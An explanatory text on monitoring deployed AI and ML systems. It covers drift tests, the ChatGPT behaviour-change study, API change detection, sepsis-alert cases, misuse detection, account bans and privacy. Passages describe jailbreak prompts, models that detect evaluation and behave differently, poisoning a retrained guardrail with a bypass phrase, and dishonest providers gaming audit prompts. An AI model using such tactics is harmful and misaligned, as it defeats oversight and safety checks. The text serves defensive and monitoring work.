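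Ötles and colleagues then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the research version. In data from the first half of the study, correcting the patients' medication histories raised the score from 0.769 to 0.787, more than any other replacement. The two pipelines gave very different scores for 46 hospital stays, and in 41 of these the live pipeline had failed to run on many days.

A heating engineer could do the same with one thermostat at a time, using a portable thermometer as the reference. But some differences may be impossible to remove. Hospital staff, for example, correct and complete records after the event, so a research database can contain information that nobody had when the live model made its prediction.

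### Fixed test sets

A *fixed test set* is a collection of inputs with known correct answers that the operator runs the model on at scheduled times. For the heating controller, engineers might choose 1,000 situations, including hard frosts and missing readings, and agree on an acceptable range of requests for each. They can then find wrong outputs that break no limit and test rare conditions without waiting for them to occur. Because the inputs stay the same, neither the weather nor the tenants can change the score.

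A steady score does not prove that the controller still suits the building. If builders remove a wall, the agreed answers become out of date. Developers may also tune a model until it does well on the set without improving it elsewhere. Rao and colleagues report that some language models have detected when they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use.

*ChatLog* (2023), an early scheduled test of a chatbot, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals.

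### The ChatGPT study and its critics

In a better-known test, reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
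| Writes code that runs without editing | 52% | 10% |
| Writes working code, after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question | 21% | 5% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question in a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |

A jailbreak prompt is written to get around a model's restrictions. The questions were identical, so the drop in answers to sensitive ones came from the service, not its users.

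The code results depended on the definition of success. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so running the answer directly would fail, even though the code itself was correct more often than before. Both measurements are useful because a customer whose software has stopped working needs to know whether to change the model or just strip out the marks.

The prime-number test drew the most criticism. In the study's first version, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had become less capable.

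Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which produced the figures in the table. These differed from the composites used in the critique, which could explain the apparent conflict between the critique and the March version's 84%. The critique excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where roughly 95% of composites have such a factor. Many of these are easy to recognise because they are even or end in 5.

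Chen and colleagues also ran the same version twice to measure how much its answers varied by chance. On a survey of opinions, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of questions in June, while repeated runs of one version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0%. Without the repeated runs, a reader could not tell how much of the 27% was random. On medical exam questions, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% because many corrections and new mistakes cancelled out.

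### Testing a model service from outside

The study compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. A customer may also want to know whether a service has changed while its label stayed the same. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, in which the customer sends the same prompts at two times or to two providers and compares the answers.

Such tests can require many long answers. Chauvin and colleagues devised a much cheaper one that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. It averages each token's log probability over several requests and computes:

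S = (1/n) · Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. For example, if a token's probability falls from 50% to 25%, its log probability falls by 0.69.

In laboratory tests on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, this method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. They had no independent record of when changes occurred. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details.

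The test does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so it works best as a signal to investigate further. It also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway supplied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that does not need them. It searches for prompts on which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the answers, then tracks only the answers to those prompts. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses answers alone.

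A dishonest provider could defeat some of these tests by recognising unusual test prompts and sending only those to the model it claims to offer, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Prompts that resemble normal traffic make this harder. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers of commercial models, notes that a pass covers only the sampled answers and does not certify the service.

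### Two versions on the same traffic

In a *side-by-side run*, two versions receive the same live inputs, but only one controls the system. Suppose violations rise after engineers install a new heating controller, and they let the old one compute its requests in the background. If both versions' requests exceed the maximum 32 times a day, the new version is not the cause of the rise. If the old version's requests exceed it 20 times a day and the new version's 32 times, the new version is probably the cause.

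Because both versions receive the same inputs, even a small sample can be informative. Of one day's 10,000 commands, both versions might exceed the maximum on 18, only the old version on 2, and only the new version on 14. If the versions were equally likely to exceed it, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. The totals in this example are 20 for the old version and 32 for the new. If those totals came from two separate days instead, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight, even with the same underlying rate.

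A loose thermometer affects both versions equally, so it does not show up as a difference between them. The background version also never affects the building, so the comparison has the same weakness as replay when actions change later inputs. Operators can also run a side-by-side test before a release. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that hospitals first run a model in a new setting without showing clinicians its output.

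### Random assignment

The operator can measure what happens when a version is in control by assigning it at random. Individual commands are too small a unit to randomize in a heating system, because the heat from one command affects the next reading. A company with 200 buildings could instead give the new controller to 100 of them, chosen at random. Both groups would then have similar weather and tenants on average, and the readings each controller receives would reflect the effects of its own earlier commands.

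Differences between buildings limit the precision of this comparison. If the buildings' average daily clip counts have a standard deviation of 8, the difference between two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 1.1. A rise from 20 to 32 clips would be obvious, but a rise from 20 to 21 would not. A longer trial would help little because the differences between buildings persist. The company can remove much of this variation by comparing each building with its own earlier rate.

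A randomized trial does not explain why one version does worse, and it can miss a fault that affects both groups. The groups can also influence each other. In a trial of two chatbot guardrails, for example, users who find a way around one may share it with users of the other. Results may also depend on the season, so a heating trial run in May gives little information about performance in January.

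### Sepsis alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic

Hospitals saw a sudden rise of this kind in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, gives patients a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts in four health systems. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

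| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with alerts more than doubled, while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share rose faster because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many lower-risk patients were absent. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to only 14%. It also cannot explain the 410 additional alerts per day. Wong and colleagues point to more severe illness among the remaining patients.

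Finlayson and colleagues describe the alerts at the University of Michigan as spurious because the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. That change is concept drift, whereas a larger share of very ill patients is covariate shift. Wong and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the alerts, so their counts don't show how much each contributed. Replaying records from 2019 could have ruled out a software fault but would not have shown this. To find out, the hospitals would have needed to check how many patients with alerts had sepsis in each period.

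The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had a reason to act before it knew the cause, because even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time.

### Poor performance from the start

The sepsis model also performed worse than its developer had reported, which no chart of alerts would have revealed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The validation data came from 2018–19, before the pandemic, and the developer's figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm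 to Bedside*.

A model that was inadequate from the beginning produces a high level of errors or violations without a rise. If developers trained the heating controller only on mild winters, its clip rate might be 0.32% from the first day. The operator would then record that rate as the baseline, and it would trigger no alarm.

To find such a problem, the operator has to compare the first months of service with the tests from before deployment. If the clip rate was 0.2% in those tests and 0.32% in service, poor training is only one possible explanation. The engineers can run the live inputs through the test software. If the rate falls to 0.2%, the live software is at fault. If it stays at 0.32%, the live inputs differ from the test inputs, and the engineers should check whether the controller's requests are right for the live inputs.

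If the tests had already given 0.32%, there would be no gap. The operator would then need an independent requirement, such as the limit in the safety case, to judge whether the controller was good enough.

### Three faults around an unchanged model

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problem to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

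| Fault | Began | Effect | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | New routing from 4 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Improbable text appeared, such as Thai characters in English answers | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug, exposed by new code | 25–26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

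The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

A fixed test set could easily have missed the problem in its early stage. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 test prompts through the normal route, and the wrong servers spoil a quarter of the answers they give. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, about eight prompts reach them and two answers fail, which is easy to mistake for chance. At 16%, about 40 answers fail. If the operator runs the prompts on a separate test server, none fail in either case.

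Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and deciding to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

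The compiler bug also shows how a repair can expose another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. Its engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding the compiler bug. They never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Matching the repair to the cause

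Naveed and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners and found that 70% had encountered problems with deployed systems, most often with model performance. Retraining will not fix a performance problem caused by a routing error or a loose thermometer. The table matches test findings to repairs in the office building.

| Finding | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Replay gives more clips than before | A software fault | Roll back or correct the software |
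| Replay is normal, but one thermostat disagrees with a portable thermometer | A sensor fault | Repair the thermostat |
| Replay is normal, and the larger requests suit the colder weather | Changed conditions | None to the controller |
| Replay is normal, but the same readings now require more heat | Concept drift | Retrain on recent, checked data |
| Inputs lie far outside the training data | Conditions the model never learned | Restrict use and rely on the fallback |
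| Clips leave rooms cold, and the boiler could safely deliver more | A limit that is too strict | Revise the limit |

Finlayson and colleagues make similar distinctions for hospitals. If a records update changes the definition of a variable, engineers may only need to map the new variable to the old one. If a disease becomes more common, they can first recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its risk figures to match observed frequencies. If new treatments are introduced, the model needs retraining on data from after their introduction. If something unexpected happens, such as the emergence of a new disease, one option is to switch the model off temporarily.

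Restricting use is often the best first step when the cause is unknown and mistakes are harmful, as with the sepsis alerts. It also gives the operator time to run the slower tests. Before raising a limit, the operator should have separate evidence that the new limit is safe, such as a new certificate from the boiler's maker. Since the log contains the raw requests, the operator can then recalculate the old counts under the new limit and still have a baseline for comparison.

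After a repair, the engineers should rerun the test that revealed the fault. If correcting the pipeline brings the count back from 320 clips to 200 when they replay the same commands, they have good evidence that they found the cause. If they replace the thermostat, retrain the controller and raise the limit on the same day, they learn less about the cause.

### Retraining on inputs from an adversary

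Retraining on logged inputs is dangerous if someone manipulated some of them to mislead the system. Suppose a tenant uses an ice pack to make a thermostat read 15 °C when the room is really at 21 °C. If engineers use this data to retrain the controller to keep rooms comfortable, it may learn to request little heat when this thermostat reads 15 °C. It will then request too little when the room really does cool to 15 °C.

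An attacker can do this deliberately, which is known as *data poisoning*. Suppose developers retrain a guardrail on its own past decisions. An attacker finds a harmless-sounding phrase that gets forbidden requests through and sends 500 of them, which the log marks as allowed. The attacker's requests may be only 5% of 10,000 training examples, but if ten ordinary requests also contain the phrase, the attacker's make up 98% of the examples with it. The retrained guardrail learns that the phrase is a sign of a harmless request, and the weakness becomes harder to fix.

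Leest and colleagues note that inputs that violate data-validation rules may indicate poisoning, but the 500 requests in this example break no such rule, so developers need other protections. They can have people label a sample without seeing the guardrail's decision, limit how many examples each account contributes, and exclude accounts under investigation for misuse. Before release, they can test the retrained model and the old one on a fixed set that users cannot contribute to. That set should include known attacks, because a poisoned model may do as well as the old one on ordinary requests.

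## Finding misuse in violation logs

Suppose the office building's clip count has again risen from 20 to 32 a day, but a replay gives normal results, the weather is ordinary for the season and every thermostat agrees with a portable thermometer. Staff can enter heating requests by hand through ten operator accounts, and the limiter checks these too. All 12 extra clips in the log came from the night caretaker's account.

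If each account were equally likely to cause each clip, all 12 would come from a single account about once in 100 billion such days. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the account's share of requests could be a good one. If the caretaker enters 90% of all manual requests, there is a 28% chance that all 12 clips come from that account. Even if the account's violation rate is far above the others', the cause may be innocent.

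| Innocent explanation | What the operator can check |
|---|---|
| The caretaker works the coldest hours | Outdoor temperatures at the time of the clips |
| The caretaker doesn't know the maximum | Whether the clips stop after an explanation |
| A program resends requests that get no reply | Identical values at regular intervals |
| Several people share the account | The staff rota and the devices that logged in |
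| An engineer is testing the limiter | The maintenance record |
| A faulty radiator leaves one office cold | The temperature in that office |

Someone else may have used the caretaker's password, in which case there is misuse but the caretaker is not responsible. The easiest first step is to ask the caretaker.

### Signals that suggest intent

The order of an account's requests can be more informative than their number. Suppose the caretaker's account requested 80, 84, 87, 88, 88.5 and 89 kW within ten minutes. The increases shrink near the limit of 88.8 kW, which suggests that someone was trying to find it exactly. Requests also rise when a building cools overnight, but they would then follow the indoor temperature, and there would be no reason for the increases to shrink just below the limit. Only the last request broke a rule, so a violation log would omit the other five. To preserve the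 pattern, the system can briefly hold each account's most recent requests and save them when a violation occurs.

Repeated near-identical requests suggest that someone wants a particular result and kept trying after the first refusal. A chatbot user seeking forbidden help might reword a question 20 times, and so might a nurse with a legitimate question about an overdose. A program with a faulty retry rule will also resend the same text until someone stops it.

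If the 12 clips came from 12 accounts, no account would stand out. The operator could then check whether the accounts share a payment method, a device or a network address, or act at the same times. Innocent accounts can also match in all of these ways. Thirty students in a class may use accounts that their university pays for, log in at the same hour and send nearly the same prompt because they are doing the same exercise.

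Careful misuse may trigger no limit at all, so an account without violations is not necessarily harmless.

### Detecting sequences of queries

Some misuse consists of many requests that each look harmless. In *model extraction*, someone sends many inputs to a model and trains a copy on its answers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that examines how each client's queries relate to one another.

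For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest stored query that came from the same client and that the model put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary queries to behave similarly. The copying attacks of the time generated artificial queries at controlled distances from earlier ones, which produces spikes in the distribution. Once a client has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

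W = (Σ a_i · d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − d̄)²

Here d_(i) is the *i*-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean distance, and the constants a_i come from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caused no false alarms and detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries. It detected a third after 5,560, but that attack's targeted queries began only after the first 5,000. On a model for road signs, PRADA missed one of four attacks at a threshold with no false alarms. At a higher threshold, it detected that attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms on the harmless series of photographs that a car takes as it approaches a sign.

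Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, addressed a different kind of misuse. An *adversarial example* is an input with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. To find one without access to the model's internals, an attacker may send thousands of slightly different versions of the same image. Their detector is *stateful*, meaning that it remembers earlier queries. It works in four steps:

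1. A neural network converts each image to 256 numbers, so that images that look alike lie close together.
2. The detector stores these numbers for each account's recent queries.
3. It computes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the store.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the account and clears the store.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if a user sent them in random order. They then ran two unmodified attacks on a classifier of small photographs. One needed 14,720 queries on average and caused 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and caused 6,377. Both attacks caused one detection for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything. If the service closes an account at each detection, the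 attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one image. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defence, the most effective one still caused 97 detections on average.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per query can be high for an account that sends many queries. An innocent user who sent 1,000 unrelated images, each with that chance of being flagged, would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on how many attacks similarity detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate. With a wider definition of "similar", a detector catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with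 Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that a similarity detector may flag.

The older detectors also work less well against later forms of copying, and *D-ADD* (2025) finds PRADA insensitive to several of them. For language models, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a whole window of traffic at once. It embeds 1,500 requests and uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare them with 20 batches of past normal requests. It sets the alarm threshold by comparing normal batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks. The table compares this method with a version of PRADA that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same task.

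| Traffic in the window | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Normal requests only | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% from an attacker | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% from an attacker | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% from an attacker | 100% | 58.2% |
| All from an attacker | 100% | 77.8% |

The normal requests in the test came from the same public collections as the reference batches. The 0.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a news event or a new group of customers would set off the alarm. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so if the window mixes many users, the operator still has to find the accounts responsible.

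### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. A detector flags 99% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 misusers and 9,999 other users, so under 1% of its flags are right. With π, *s* and *q* as in the earlier formula for logged violations, but for accounts instead of actions (here 0.01%, 99% and 1%), the probability that a flagged account belongs to a misuser is:

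P(misuse | flag) = s·π / (s·π + q·(1 − π))

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. Its example is a medical test with the same numbers. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and the test is 99% accurate, a positive result means only about a 1% chance of illness. People tend to overlook how rare the disease is.

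In the example, raising *s* from 99% to 100% would catch one more misuser but would not reduce the 9,999 false flags. Lowering *q* from 1% to 0.1% would cut the false flags to about 1,000, and 9% of flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, *q* would have to be about 0.01%. False flags also accumulate over repeated checks. If each innocent user has an independent 1% chance of being flagged every month, about 11% of them will have been flagged at least once after a year.

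A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that innocent users flagged by the first are no more likely than other innocent users to be flagged by the second. In the table, each signal is assumed to flag 99% of misusers and 1% of other users, and the provider acts only on accounts flagged by every signal listed.

| Signals | Misusers | Other users | Share of flags that are right |
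|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, with a shared cause | 98 | 3,000 | 3% |

In the last row, 30% of the innocent users with the first flag also have the second. This overlap is a realistic worry because one harmless habit often sets off several signals. For example, a programmer who tests network security uses words that trigger a misuse classifier and make the model refuse, and then rewords the request. The provider records a flag, a refusal and a repetition, all of which come from the programmer's job.

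Signals of different kinds are more likely to be independent. Payment records, for example, have little to do with the wording of a prompt. A complaint from another person is also useful, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes combining automatic detection with user reports. But a complaint may not be independent, because the person may have seen the same misleading text that the classifier flagged.

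These calculations also assume that the number of misusers is known. A provider can count the flags that reviewers confirm, but it rarely knows how many misusers it missed.

### Combining flags by account

Providers combine signals in stages and leave much of the judgement to people. In Microsoft's monitoring of its Azure OpenAI service, classifiers first sort prompts and answers by type of harm and severity. Other software then looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. Authorised employees may read the flagged content and confirm or correct the result. If abusive behaviour passes a threshold, Microsoft can notify the customer and take further action.

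A system that looks for misuse in violation logs needs the number of requests each account sends as well as its number of flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. A company that sends 20,000 harmless requests should expect about 20 false flags, while a person who sends 50 should expect 0.05. Five flags on the person's account are therefore much more surprising than 20 on the company's. The five flags may still share one innocent cause, since a classifier that wrongly flags a harmless topic will flag it each time the person raises it.

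One account can also serve many people. If a company builds a chatbot on Azure OpenAI, a single abusive customer could make the company's whole account look suspicious. Microsoft can produce a list of "potentially abusive" users within an account, but the list relies on user information that the company sends with its requests.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which looks for patterns across accounts. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then converts the summaries to embeddings, groups similar ones and has a model give each group a title. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

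Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff review suspicious groups and that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone. They also warn that Clio may miss a rare event, such as one very harmful request, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share.

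OpenAI also often investigates linked accounts together. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a set of accounts that sought information about people in the United States and drafted emails that looked like attempts to manipulate them. The users claimed to work for a Hong Kong company, but they wrote in the simplified characters usual in mainland China, worked mostly during mainland business hours and hid their location with VPNs. Each of these facts is also true of many innocent people, so they were informative only in combination with each other and with the content of the requests.

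Many requests in misuse cases would look harmless alone. Scammers who posed as lawyers mostly asked ChatGPT for translations. Some users in a romance-scam network revealed the scam when they asked for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who uploaded a document that set out their aims. A violation log would contain none of these requests unless a separate check had stopped them.

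A provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. In the February report, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) notes that more and more of the groups OpenAI stops appear to use several companies' models. Even within its own service, OpenAI could not verify the romance scammers' claims that they were earning thousands of dollars a day.

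### Copying by linked accounts

The largest published case of linked accounts involved copying a language model by distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
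| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |

Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which a busy ordinary user could reach. In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless in itself. Anthropic considers the pattern distinctive when variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at synchronised times. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

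Anthropic named the laboratories based on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It expresses high confidence but has not published the underlying records, and the laboratories are its competitors. Just Security, a website on law and security policy, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar harvesting by DeepSeek employees, which gives Anthropic's account some support.

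Some of the accounts belonged to resellers, who mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If a provider closes all of these accounts, it also cuts off customers who may not have known about the copying.

### Wrongful flags and appeals

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers. A language model scored how concerning each conversation was, and they compared these scores with the classifiers' flags. The scores and flags generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information, as well as conversations about security-related programming and the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed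 translations of sexually explicit text. Because the comparison treats the language model's scores as correct, it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

Security researchers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because their work resembles misuse. They test limits on purpose, repeat requests with small changes and sometimes use several accounts. A provider can register researchers and exempt them from some checks, but Anthropic says security research programmes were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has therefore tightened the checks on applicants, which also makes the programmes harder for honest researchers to join.

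Worried users can also trigger violations that look like misuse. Someone who has received a threatening message may paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, so the logged text matches what the scammer wrote. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets may ask about the dangerous dose several times in a few minutes. Reviewers need the surrounding conversation because the flagged sentence alone may not show why the person asked.

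Users can contest a flag only if they know about it, and the covert limits Anthropic first placed on Fable 5 would have hidden the flag from them. For closed accounts, Anthropic offers an appeal form and publishes totals. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*. The late-2025 figures for appeals and reversals come from No AI Lockout, a users' campaign that reproduces Anthropic's data.

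| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. More misuse, more users or stricter detection could each explain part of the rise, and the totals do not include the number of active accounts, which is needed to calculate a ban rate. Some bans are also for reasons other than misuse, since Anthropic bans accounts created in unsupported countries.

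The share of wrongful bans is equally uncertain. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but many wrongly banned users may never have appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That is probably too high, because people who run thousands of fraudulent accounts have little reason to appeal each ban. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having staff review a random sample of all bans.

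No AI Lockout calls for every appeal to lead to a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. A detailed reason helps an innocent user correct a mistake, but it can also help a misuser learn what triggers the detector. A provider could reduce this conflict by stating the rule and the approximate date of the violation without revealing the signals behind the decision. It could also suspend one feature instead of the whole account while a person reviews the case.

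### Privacy and surveillance

Reviewers might have to read the conversations of 9,999 innocent people to find the 99 misusers in the earlier example. Linking a user's accounts also reveals more about that user than any single conversation does.

Clio's general reports on usage limit this exposure. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description with private details. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output when they audited 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) challenges Clio's protections by studying how private information could be extracted from such summaries.

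Clio has weaker privacy protections when Anthropic uses it to search for misuse. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It does this because a minimum size would hide small groups of misusers, and staff cannot close an account without identifying it. Because of these differences, evidence about the privacy of Clio's general reports does not apply to its use in investigations.

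Tamkin and colleagues recognise that a system like Clio could threaten civil liberties and that users may find it invasive even if it works as intended. A tool that finds scams could also find political dissent if someone changed the search. They argue that strict access limits, short summaries in place of full conversations and a ban on analysis by location reduce the danger, and that publishing the design lets outsiders criticise it. Most of these safeguards are internal rules that outsiders cannot easily check and the company could change.

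Microsoft also restricts its reviewers, who must use secure workstations and get a manager's approval for each period of access. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area work there. Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring, and Anthropic similarly excludes some trusted organisations from Clio. These exemptions protect confidential work, but they make misuse inside those organisations harder to find and give large customers more privacy than individuals can usually get.

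The order of the checks also affects how much reviewers read. If they open conversations only after a second, independent signal also flags a user, they read those of about 100 innocent users instead of 9,999, and they miss one of the 99 misusers. If the two signals share a cause, as in the 30% example, reviewers still read the conversations of 3,000 innocent users.
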